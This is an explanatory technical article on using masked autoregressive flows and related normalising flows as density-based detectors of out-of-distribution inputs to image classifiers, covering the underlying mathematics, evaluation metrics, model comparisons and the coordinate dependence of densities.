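# Masked autoregressive flows as density estimators for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to image classifiers

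## Why estimate the density of a classifier's inputs

A masked autoregressive flow (MAF) is a neural network that computes a probability density for any input of a fixed size, such as the pixel values of an image. The density is high where the network's training data are concentrated and low where they are sparse. MAFs are normalising flows, which turn data into simple noise through a chain of invertible steps. Because the steps are invertible, a flow computes the density exactly, whereas many other image models can only approximate it.

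Researchers can use such a model to screen an image classifier's inputs. They fit the flow to the classifier's training images, then treat any new image with a low density as suspect. They hope to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, and thereby catch a good share of the classifier's mistakes.

### Why a classifier's own confidence is not enough

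An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, which produces one number per class. The numbers sum to one, the largest determines the predicted class, and there is normally no entry for "none of these". If a network trained only on cats and dogs is given an image of an airplane, its two numbers still sum to one. They may not be close to a half each, because the airplane may have features that separate cats from dogs, in which case the network mislabels it confidently (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*). Networks are ordinarily "not trained to reduce their confidence for novel inputs" (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019, *Outside the Box*). Deployed vision systems often accept confident predictions automatically, so a confident error goes through unnoticed (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*).

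The cause lies in what the softmax estimates. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, writes the probability of class $C_k$ for an input $x$ using Bayes' theorem:

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid C_k)\,P(C_k)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x \mid C_k)$ is the density of inputs within the class, $P(C_k)$ is the share of the class in the data, and $p(x)$ is the density of inputs overall. Since $p(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all the classes, dividing by it preserves the proportions between classes but removes the information about how common inputs like $x$ are.

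Bishop's simplest case illustrates this with a single input variable and two classes whose Gaussian densities have equal variance. Suppose the means are −1 and 1, the variance is 1 and the classes are equally common. The probability of the right-hand class is then $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. At $x = 10$ this is within about two billionths of 1, although the overall density there is about $5 \times 10^{-19}$ and training data would essentially never include such a point. At $x = 0$ the overall density reaches its peak of 0.24, but the two classes are equally probable, so the classifier can do no better than chance.

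Bishop also describes the reject option, the standard remedy for doubtful cases. If the largest class probability falls below a threshold, the classifier makes no decision and passes the input to a human expert or a slower system. In the example, that rule rejects points near 0 but accepts $x = 10$. It handles ambiguity between known classes, but detecting unfamiliar inputs requires checking $p(x)$ itself.

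### The density-threshold proposal

The usual source for that check is Bishop (1994), *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop was concerned with industrial applications, where it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine use, and novel inputs were an important potential source of errors. He related the novelty of an input to the reliability of the network's output, and tested his novelty measure on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with first proposing generative models (models of the inputs themselves) for OOD detection, with a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood as the decision rule.

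For an image classifier, the procedure goes like this:

1. Fit a density model $p(x)$ to the classifier's training images, ignoring their labels.
2. Compute $\log p(x)$ for held-out images from the same distribution, which the density model did not train on.
3. Pick a threshold $\lambda$ so that a chosen share of the held-out images, say 95%, have a density above it. With 10,000 held-out images, that means sorting them and cutting just above the 500th lowest.
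4. For each new image, use the classifier's answer if $p(x) > \lambda$, and refuse to predict otherwise.

The threshold is set on held-out images because a flexible model can assign higher densities to its training images than to new images of the same kind. A threshold set on the training images would then reject too many new images of that kind. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, define the inliers as the set $\{x : p(x) > \lambda\}$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold, and treat all other inputs as outliers.

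A density model can be trained without examples of OOD data, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything a camera might capture. It is also separate from the classifier, so an engineer can add one to a finished system without retraining the classifier. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls density models well suited to serving as a separate novelty rejector. The approach should work because the classifier probably had too few samples in a low-density region to learn a reliable decision there, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

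Others had put a threshold on an input density before Bishop. Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, cites papers from 1977 and 1993 that did so, and he took a similar approach at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to monitor the large antennas that track spacecraft. A neural network sorted sensor readings into normal operation and a few common faults, but an antenna can fail in thousands of ways, and a classifier of this type is built on the assumption that its list of classes is complete. During one test, the sensors picked up large disturbances of unknown origin. The network alone classified the readings as abnormal but assigned them to one of the known faults. When a density model was added, the system assigned the same readings to an extra "unknown" state.

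Smyth did not set the threshold by hand. He assumed a density for inputs of unknown origin and applied Bayes' rule, and his version is worth a few lines of algebra because it exposes an assumption in everyone else's. Suppose that unknown inputs have a flat density $u$ over the input space and that a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs are unknown. Then

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{u\pi}{u\pi + p(x)(1-\pi)}$$

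which exceeds one half exactly when $p(x) < u\pi/(1-\pi)$. That is a density threshold. So thresholding the density amounts to betting that novel inputs spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. Novel photographs do nothing of the kind (a random point in pixel space looks like television static), and Smyth himself called the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed".

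The density models of the time were mostly mixtures of Gaussians or kernel estimates, which place a small bump of density on each training point, and they worked poorly with many variables. Smyth's density model used only 2 of his classifier's 12 input features, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Flows can evaluate a density on whole images, which let researchers try the old proposal on raw pixels. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) lists density evaluation as one of a flow's two basic operations, along with drawing samples. Researchers then found likelihood inversion, in which a model gives OOD data a higher density than its own training data. They are still working on this problem, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

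### Low density, foreign origin and classifier error

The proposal conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether an input has low density, whether it came from another distribution, and whether the classifier is wrong about it.

Anyone with the input, the fitted model and the threshold can compute whether the density is low. The image alone may not show whether it came from another distribution, because that depends on how it was produced. The classifier's correctness depends on its prediction and the true label. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) separates an "outlier label", which records a shift in distribution whatever the classifier does, from a "failure label", which is 1 when the prediction differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. It criticizes most work on OOD detection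 for stating that its purpose is to detect failures but testing against the outlier label.

It is easy to find inputs for which the answers differ. A low-density input need not come from another distribution, because every distribution has rare members, and a threshold that passes 95% of in-distribution images flags the other 5%. An input that does come from another distribution may well be classified correctly if the change is what Li and colleagues call a covariate shift, where the image changes but its correct label does not, as when a cartoon of a dog replaces a photograph of one. The classifier is certain to be wrong only under a semantic shift, where the image belongs to none of its classes. Classifiers also make many errors on ordinary inputs, as in the coin toss at $x = 0$ above.

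Suppose a classifier with 90% accuracy on in-distribution images receives 1,000 such images and 100 images of unknown classes. It makes 100 errors on the in-distribution images and 100 on the unknown classes. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the errors on unknown classes, which are half of the total. Ranking inputs by how likely the classifier is to be wrong, whatever distribution they come from, is called misclassification detection. Whether density helps with that task needs to be tested separately.

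### Densities, nats and bits

Integrating a density over a region gives the probability of that region, $P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$. The density itself is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that interval. Machine learning papers often use "likelihood" for the density that a trained model assigns to data, and the two words mean the same thing here.

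Image densities are extremely large or small numbers, so researchers work with their natural logarithm, the log-density, measured in nats. Its value depends on the scale of the pixels. Dividing all the pixel values of a 3,072-value image by 256 adds $3072 \times \ln 256$, or about 17,000 nats, to every log-density. This doesn't change the ranking of images, but comparing raw log-densities between two papers is risky unless both used the same scale.

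Bits per dimension is a tidier unit. For an image with $D$ values,

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\ln p(x)}{D \ln 2}$$

with pixel values conventionally on the scale from 0 to 255. Lower means a higher density, which takes some getting used to. A model that spread its density evenly over all 256 levels of every pixel would score 8. For a 3,072-value image, 3 bits per dimension is a log-density of about −6,388 nats, and a gap of just 0.1 is about 213 nats, a ratio of more than $10^{92}$ between the two densities. Small differences in this unit are not small.

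### Scoring a detector

Count an input as positive when the detector flags it as OOD. The true positive rate is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake. (Many papers swap the roles. Their "FPR95" is the share of OOD inputs that slip through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.)

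Both rates depend on the threshold. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means OOD inputs tend to score higher.

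If three in-distribution images have log-densities of −2, −3 and −5, and two OOD images have −4 and −6, then the in-distribution image has the higher log-density in five of the six pairs. The exception is the pair −5 and −4. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. The same value comes from the area under the ROC curve. A threshold of −5.5 detects one of the two OOD images with no false positives, and detecting the other as well raises the false positive rate to one third, so the area is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = \tfrac56$.

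AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. If 100 images in 100,000 are OOD, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% raises 4,995 false alarms, and even if it catches all 100 OOD images, about 98% of its flags are wrong. For such cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are correct and recall is the true positive rate.

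AUROC also measures misclassification detection, with correct and incorrect predictions in place of in-distribution and OOD inputs. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the error rate among accepted inputs averaged over all thresholds. A lower AURC is better, and a more accurate classifier lowers it even if the ranking of inputs is no better.

### The image datasets

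Most experiments train a model on one public dataset and treat another as out-of-distribution. "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN" means that the model was trained on CIFAR-10. A flow accepts inputs of only one size, so researchers pair datasets with matching formats or shrink the larger images.

| Dataset | What the images show | Usual size in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in greyscale | 28 × 28 (784 values) |
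| FashionMNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, in the same format as MNIST | 28 × 28 (784 values) |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs in ten classes: six kinds of animal and four of vehicle | 32 × 32 (3,072 values) |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar photographs in 100 narrower classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 (3,072 values) |
| SVHN | Street View House Numbers: colour photographs of digits on buildings | 32 × 32 (3,072 values) |
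| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces | Shrunk, often to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet | Over a million photographs of animals, objects and scenes, usually in 1,000 classes | Shrunk, often to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 |

Researchers call an OOD input near if its content resembles the training data and far if it does not. For a classifier of apes and bears, Jaeger and colleagues count a meerkat as near OOD and a house number as far OOD. In their experiments, the two CIFAR datasets are near to each other, and SVHN is far from both. They find the word "near" misleading because a breed of ape missing from the training data would be even nearer, and OOD tests usually leave such cases out. The distinction also depends on what a person would say the image shows. A density model on pixels uses only pixel values, so far OOD inputs are not necessarily easier for it to detect.

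## How a masked autoregressive flow computes a log-density

A MAF treats an image as a list of numbers in a fixed order. It uses the earlier numbers to predict each number and a margin of error for that prediction. The log-density is high when the true values fall close to the predictions and the margins are narrow.

Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray (2017) derived the model in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* by treating the autoregressive model, an older kind of density model, as a normalising flow. Both views give the same formula for the log-density.

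### From the chain rule to the formula

The chain rule of probability splits the density of $D$ variables into one-dimensional factors:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The factorization is exact for any ordering of the variables. The approximation comes from the form chosen for each factor. In a single MAF layer, each factor is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\exp(\alpha_i)$, and a neural network computes both $\mu_i$ and $\alpha_i$ from $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$. Nothing comes before $x_1$, so $\mu_1$ and $\alpha_1$ are constants. The network outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation because a logarithm can be any real number, while a standard deviation must be positive.

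To generate an image from this model, a program draws a standard normal number $u_i$ for each variable in turn and sets $x_i = u_i \exp(\alpha_i) + \mu_i$. Solving for $u_i$ gives the inverse:

$$u_i = (x_i - \mu_i)\exp(-\alpha_i)$$

$u_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the true value differs from the prediction. Every image corresponds to exactly one list of $u_i$ and vice versa, so the model is a normalising flow, an invertible map between images and Gaussian noise.

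The density of any normalising flow follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$p(x) = \pi(u)\left|\det \frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $\pi$ is the standard normal density of the noise, and $\partial u/\partial x$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every $u_i$ with respect to every $x_j$. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map from $x$ to $u$ multiplies the volume of a tiny region around $x$. As Papamakarios and colleagues explain in their review of flows, the region must hold the same probability before and after the map. If the map doubles the region's volume, the density at $x$ must therefore be twice the density at $u$.

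Computing a determinant normally takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, or about 29 billion for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A MAF avoids this because $u_i$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$. All the entries above the Jacobian's diagonal are therefore zero, and the determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which here are $\exp(-\alpha_i)$. The way $\mu_i$ and $\alpha_i$ respond to earlier pixels affects only the entries below the diagonal, which drop out. The log-determinant, or volume term, is just $-\sum_i \alpha_i$, and the log-density is

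$$\ln p(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi \;-\; \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{D} u_i^2 \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i$$

Apart from the constant, the formula has an error term, which lowers the density when values differ from their predictions, and the volume term, which raises the density when the predicted standard deviations are small.

### A two-pixel example

For example, a model of two-pixel images could have $\mu_1 = 0$, $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\mu_2 = 1.5\,x_1$ and $\alpha_2 = \ln 0.5$. Given the first pixel, the second then has mean $1.5\,x_1$ and standard deviation 0.5. The constant is $-\ln 2\pi = -1.8379$ and the volume term is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.6931$, so together they add −1.1447 to the log-density of every input.

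| Input | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Error term | $\ln p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (2 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 1 | −1 | −2.14 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (−1 − 1.5) / 0.5 = −5 | −13 | −14.14 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.14 |

The log-density at (1, 2) is 12 nats higher than at (1, −1), so the density is about 160,000 times higher. The difference comes entirely from $u_2$, which lowers the log-density by 0.5 nats at (1, 2) and by 12.5 nats at (1, −1). The density at (1, −1) is low because a second pixel of −1 is unlikely when the first is 1. Over all inputs, the second pixel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so neither value is unusual on its own, and −1 is closer to the mean than 2 is. The density is highest at (0, 0), where the log-density is 1 nat higher than at (1, 2), with half the difference coming from each pixel.

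The volume term makes no difference here because both $\alpha_i$ are constants. In a trained MAF they vary with the earlier pixels. If $\alpha_2$ fell to $\ln 0.05$ whenever the first pixel was close to 0, the log-density of (0, 0) would rise by $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, although the prediction errors would still be zero.

Such effects add up in real images. If the network predicts standard deviations 10% smaller for all 3,072 values of one image than for those of another, this adds about 324 nats to the first image's log-density relative to the second's. An image whose pixels are easy to predict from earlier ones, such as a patch of clear sky, can therefore get a very high density.

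### Masks compute every term in one pass

Using a separate network for each of the 3,072 predictions would take far too much computation. Papamakarios and colleagues note in their review that early work on forerunners of flows dismissed the autoregressive approach for this reason. A recurrent network can share its weights across the predictions, but it has to process the pixels one at a time.

MAF instead uses the Masked Autoencoder for Distribution Estimation (MADE), which Germain and colleagues introduced in 2015. MADE is a feedforward network that takes the whole image as input and outputs every $\mu_i$ and $\alpha_i$ together. It multiplies each weight matrix by a mask of zeros and ones to remove the connections that would make $\mu_i$ depend on $x_i$ or later pixels.

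The masks follow from a numbering of the units:

1. Input $x_i$ gets degree $i$.
2. Each hidden unit gets a degree between 1 and $D$.
3. The outputs for variable $i$ get degree $i - 1$.
4. A unit may receive connections only from units of equal or lower degree.

With three pixels, the outputs for $x_1$ have degree 0. No hidden unit has a degree that low, so these outputs are constants. The outputs for $x_2$ have degree 1 and connect only to hidden units of degree 1, which connect only to $x_1$. The outputs for $x_3$ also connect to hidden units of degree 2, so they depend on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The same rule works with any number of hidden layers. For CIFAR-10, Papamakarios and colleagues used fewer hidden units than inputs and assigned the hidden degrees at random.

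One pass through the masked network therefore gives all the terms of the log-density. Generating an image is far slower because it takes $D$ passes, with each $\mu_i$ computed only after $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$ have been generated. This doesn't slow down an OOD detector, which never needs to generate images.

### Why the layers are stacked and reordered

A single layer is seriously limited because each factor is a Gaussian, which has only one peak. Whether this matters can depend on the order of the variables. Papamakarios and colleagues give the example of a density in which $x_2$ is Gaussian with variance 4, and $x_1$ is Gaussian with mean $x_2^2/4$ and variance 1. A layer that starts with $x_2$ can represent this density exactly, but one that starts with $x_1$ cannot, because the distribution of $x_2$ given $x_1$ can have two peaks. When $x_1 = 4$, for example, $x_2$ is likely to be near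 3.7 or −3.7 and rarely near 0.

Nobody knows the best order for the pixels of a photograph. MAF's answer is to stack several layers. If the $u_i$ from one layer do not look like independent Gaussian noise, a second layer models their density, a third layer models the noise from the second, and so on. With $K$ layers,

$$\ln p(x) = \ln \pi\!\left(u^{(K)}\right) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i^{(k)}$$

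where $u^{(K)}$ is the output of the last layer. MAF reverses the order of the variables from each layer to the next. Reordering doesn't change volumes, so it adds nothing to the formula. In the example above, a stack of five layers learned the two-peaked density even though its first layer had the wrong order.

Papamakarios and colleagues also put batch normalisation between layers, which rescales each variable by its mean and variance. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of 100 images. At test time they come from the whole training set, so an image's density doesn't depend on which other images the detector is processing, and the rescaling adds the same amount to every image's volume term.

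In *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference*, Papamakarios (2019) listed as an open question whether a deep enough stack can represent any density. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *STARFLOW* that three or more layers with alternating orders can approximate any continuous density. With two layers in opposite orders, the distribution of a pixel given the earlier ones becomes a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians, which can take any shape. The last pixel in the order keeps a single Gaussian, so the proof needs a third layer. The result concerns what the model can represent, and training may still produce a much worse fit.

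### Training by maximum likelihood

Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average of $\ln p(x)$ over the training images. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. For a single layer, without the constant, the loss for one image is

$$\frac12 \sum_i u_i^2 + \sum_i \alpha_i$$

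Larger standard deviations shrink the $u_i$, which raises the log-density, but they also increase the $\alpha_i$, which lowers it. Suppose the prediction errors for some pixel have a root-mean-square size of $r$, and its $\alpha$ is a constant. The pixel's average loss is $\tfrac12 r^2 e^{-2\alpha} + \alpha$, which is lowest when $e^{\alpha} = r$. The best standard deviation is therefore the root-mean-square error, and each halving of that error then raises the average log-density by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Training therefore rewards accurate prediction of pixels from earlier pixels.

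The loss involves only training images. Raising the density in one place lowers it somewhere else, because the density must integrate to 1, but no term in the loss lowers it for any particular unfamiliar image. To limit overfitting, Papamakarios and colleagues stopped training once the log-density of held-out validation images had not improved for 30 passes through the data.

### Preparing the images

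Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a model of continuous data could increase its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower and taller spikes on those 256 values. To prevent this, researchers add uniform noise as wide as one pixel level, a step called dequantisation. An image's log-density therefore changes slightly with each draw of the noise.

Papamakarios and colleagues then divided the values by 256 and applied a logit transform:

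$$x = \operatorname{logit}\!\left(\lambda + (1 - 2\lambda)\frac{z}{256}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $z$ is the noisy pixel value. The logit stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole real line, where a Gaussian model is at home. The small constant $\lambda$, which was 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and $10^{-6}$ for MNIST, keeps black and white pixels from going to infinity. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the values run from about −2.9 to 2.9.

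The logit changes log-densities by an amount that depends on the image, whereas division by a constant shifts them all equally. Converting a log-density from logit space back to pixel values adds $-\ln[\sigma(x_i)(1-\sigma(x_i))]$ for each value, where $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit, plus a constant. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the first term is 1.39 nats for a mid-grey value and 3.05 for a black or white one. Over 3,072 values, an all-black image gains about 5,100 nats more than an all-grey one. The same trained flow can therefore rank two images in opposite orders in logit space and pixel space, so an OOD detector's results are hard to interpret unless its makers specify which space they used.

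### Adding class labels

A classifier's training images have labels, and a MAF can use them. In the class-conditional version, the label $y$ is an extra input to every layer, with no masking, and the flow computes $p(x \mid y)$. The label of a new image is unknown, so Papamakarios and colleagues averaged over the ten classes:

$$p(x) = \sum_{y} p(x \mid y)\,p(y), \qquad p(y) = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

This takes ten passes instead of one. If the density under one class is far higher than under the other nine, the result is that class's log-density minus $\ln 10$.

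The labels made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 a ten-layer MAF averaged 3,058 nats per test image with labels and 3,049 without, with error bars of 26 either way. On MNIST it did slightly worse with labels. (Early versions of the paper misreported the conditional results because of a bug in the calculation, so older citations of them may be wrong.)

Information theory suggests why conditioning on the class could gain so little. A label for one of ten equally common classes carries at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, of information, so conditioning a perfect model on the true class raises the log-density by no more than that on average. A classifier's task concerns only those 2.3 nats, but log-densities run to thousands, so nearly all of the density describes things other than the class.

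### Checking the noise

If a MAF fits its data well, the $u_i$ it computes from real images should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Papamakarios and colleagues recommend checking the model this way. They prove that the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model equals the divergence from the distribution of the $u_i$ to the standard normal, so any misfit to the images also makes the $u_i$ non-normal. In the two-variable example above, the $u_i$ from the badly ordered single layer were visibly non-Gaussian when plotted.

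The same idea can apply to a single image. A CIFAR-10 image yields 3,072 values of $u_i$, enough to compare their histogram with a bell curve and to look for correlations between them. If an image mapped to $u_i = 1$ for every $i$, the sum of squares would be 3,072, exactly the average for Gaussian noise, so the error term would be unremarkable even though 3,072 identical values are plainly not random draws. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) builds an OOD detector on this principle, using a continuous flow, which transforms the data by solving a differential equation, instead of a MAF.

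### Inverse autoregressive flow, RealNVP and Glow

Most OOD experiments have used relatives of MAF, so the differences between those models and MAF matter when interpreting the evidence. They all shift and scale variables by amounts that a network computes, but they differ in which inputs the network uses.

| Model | What determines the shift and scale of a variable in one layer | Passes per layer to compute a given image's density | Passes per layer to generate an image |
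|---|---|---|---|
| MAF | All earlier data values | 1 | $D$ |
| Inverse autoregressive flow | All earlier noise values | $D$ | 1 |
| RealNVP | The part of the input that the layer leaves unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Glow | As in RealNVP, with colour channels mixed between layers | 1 | 1 |

An inverse autoregressive flow (IAF) computes $\mu_i$ and $\alpha_i$ from $u_1, \dots, u_{i-1}$ instead of $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$. In the two-pixel example, $\mu_2$ would be $1.5\,u_1$. Generation is fast because all the noise is available at the start. But the noise for a camera image is unknown, so the program has to recover $u_1$ before it can compute $\mu_2$, and so on through the image. This slow evaluation makes IAF a poor choice for OOD detection. Kingma and colleagues designed it in 2016 for variational inference, a method of approximating probability distributions in which the flow only has to evaluate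 its own samples.

RealNVP, by Dinh and colleagues, is a coupling flow. Each layer copies one part of the input and uses it to compute the shifts and scales for the rest. Papamakarios and colleagues show that such a layer is a MAF layer with most of the dependencies removed, in which $\mu_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are zero for the copied variables and depend only on the copied variables for the rest. The next layer has to copy a different part, or some variables would never change. NICE, the predecessor of RealNVP, shifts variables without scaling them, so its coupling layers contribute nothing to the volume term.

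Coupling layers are fast in both directions but less flexible than MAF layers. In their review, Papamakarios and colleagues place the two designs at the ends of a spectrum. A layer can split the input into any number of parts, from two (a coupling layer) to $D$ (a MAF layer), and transform each part using the ones before it.

Glow, which Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, is a coupling flow for images. Between its coupling layers, it uses an invertible 1 × 1 convolution, which multiplies the $C$ channel values at every location by the same learned $C \times C$ matrix $V$. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$, this adds $HW \ln|\det V|$ to the log-density. Glow also rescales each channel by a learned amount. After training, both contributions are the same for every image, so any difference in volume term between two images comes from the coupling layers.

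### CIFAR-10 in 2017

Papamakarios and colleagues compared MADE, RealNVP and MAF on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over test images, without class labels.

| Model | Log-density in logit space (nats) | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 2,367 | 4.63 |
| MADE (equivalent to a one-layer MAF) | 147 | 5.67 |
| RealNVP, 5 layers | 2,576 | 4.53 |
| MAF, 5 layers | 2,936 | 4.36 |
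| MAF, 10 layers | 3,049 | 4.31 |

A five-layer MAF did better than a plain Gaussian, but a single layer did far worse. The comparison with RealNVP is a fair test of the two kinds of layer because both models used general-purpose networks, but the RealNVP tested was not the version that Dinh and colleagues had designed for images. The best model on MNIST was a single MADE layer with a mixture of ten Gaussians for each pixel, which scored 1.41 bits per dimension, against 1.89 for the five-layer MAF.

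MAF was not designed specifically for images. Its layers contained no information about which pixels were neighbours, and its generated CIFAR-10 images were poor. By 2019 the coupling flow Flow++ had reached 3.08 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). This was 1.23 bits per dimension better than MAF, or about 2,600 nats per image. A weak OOD result from the original MAF might therefore be due to how poorly it models images rather than a flaw in the density approach.

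### TarFlow and its successors

*Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduced TarFlow (Transformer AutoRegressive Flow). TarFlow keeps MAF's formula and alternating orders but replaces the simple masked networks with Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The Transformer's causal mask blocks information from later positions, which serves the same purpose as MADE's masks.

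TarFlow also works on patches instead of single numbers. Its configuration with the best likelihood cuts a 64 by 64 image into 1,024 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, each holding 12 numbers. In each block, one network computes the shifts and scales for all 12 numbers in a patch from the earlier patches. This puts TarFlow between a coupling flow and a MAF on the spectrum described above. If each patch held a single number, TarFlow would be a MAF. The model has eight blocks, each with eight layers of attention.

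On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, a standard benchmark for likelihood, TarFlow scored 2.99 bits per dimension, compared with 3.81 for Glow and 3.69 for Flow++. The best earlier result in the comparison by Zhai and colleagues was 3.20, from a diffusion-type model. The gap between TarFlow and Glow is about 7,000 nats per image. Like MAF, TarFlow can compute a density in parallel but must generate images sequentially, as *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) points out.

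Zhai and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered, this time judging the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far their statistics are from those of real images, so lower is better. The standard model scored 5.7. Fixing every $\alpha_i$ at zero, so that the flow could only shift values, raised the FID to 51.0, and replacing the autoregressive layers with coupling layers raised it to 20.4. A single block failed completely, much as the single MADE layer had on CIFAR-10.

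Zhai and colleagues trained separate TarFlow models for likelihood and for image generation. They trained the model with the record likelihood using the usual narrow uniform noise, but models trained this way had numerical problems and could not generate sensible images. For generation, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of around 0.05, on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which is more than ten times the spread of the uniform noise. A flow trained this way gives the density of noisy images. Anyone building an OOD detector from TarFlow has to choose between the two models, and sample quality doesn't show which would work better.

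STARFlow, by Gu and colleagues, moves further from pixel densities. It first compresses a 256 by 256 image to a 32 by 32 grid with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that encode and decode images. It then adds noise to the grid and fits the flow to the result. The flow's density is still exact, but it is a density over noisy codes rather than pixels. Two different images that the autoencoder maps to the same code would get the same density.

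Research since then has concentrated on image quality. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) uses FID to compare its successor to TarFlow with other models. *SRC-Flow* (2026) also uses FID, and lists scores of 4.69 for TarFlow, 2.40 for STARFlow and 1.65 for its own model on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. In October 2026, *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still described the TarFlow design as the state of the art among flows for sample fidelity and scalability. A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to December 2026 found no likelihood below 2.99 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

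The same search found no test of a TarFlow-type model as an OOD detector. Recent work on flow-based detection has used other flows. For example, the main experiments in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* use Glow and ResFlow, a flow made of invertible residual networks. TarFlow's likelihood record doesn't show whether it would work as a detector, because the record is an average over only held-out images of the same kind as the training data. Detection depends on how the density of those images compares with the density of unfamiliar ones.

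## Mathematical arguments about density as a sign of unfamiliarity

A flow that matched its training distribution perfectly could still give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. If this explains the high densities that flows give unfamiliar photographs, better flows won't fix the problem. Some researchers instead attribute those densities to errors in the flows.

Here, $P$ is the distribution of the training images, $Q$ is a distribution of OOD images, and $p$ is the density that the flow computes. A flow is perfect if $p$ is the true density of $P$.

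### Densities depend on the coordinates

Suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. Recording $y = x^2$ instead preserves the same information, because each value of $x$ gives exactly one value of $y$ and vice versa. But the density of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is 5 at $y = 0.01$ and 0.56 at $y = 0.81$. A threshold that rejects the least dense 5% of $y$ values rejects every $x$ above 0.95. With $\sqrt{x}$ in place of $x^2$, the same rule would reject every $x$ below 0.05.

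This follows from the change-of-variables formula that flows themselves rely on: density falls where a map stretches space and rises where it squeezes space. Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, an object's status as an anomaly should not depend on which invertible description of it someone happened to record. They then prove that densities violate this principle about as badly as they could. Take any strictly positive density $p$ on a convex set, and any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Then there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates after which the density at every point equals $s(x)$. Only the last coordinate has to change:

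$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

The slope of $z_D$ with respect to $x_D$ is $p/s$, and dividing $p$ by that slope leaves $s$.

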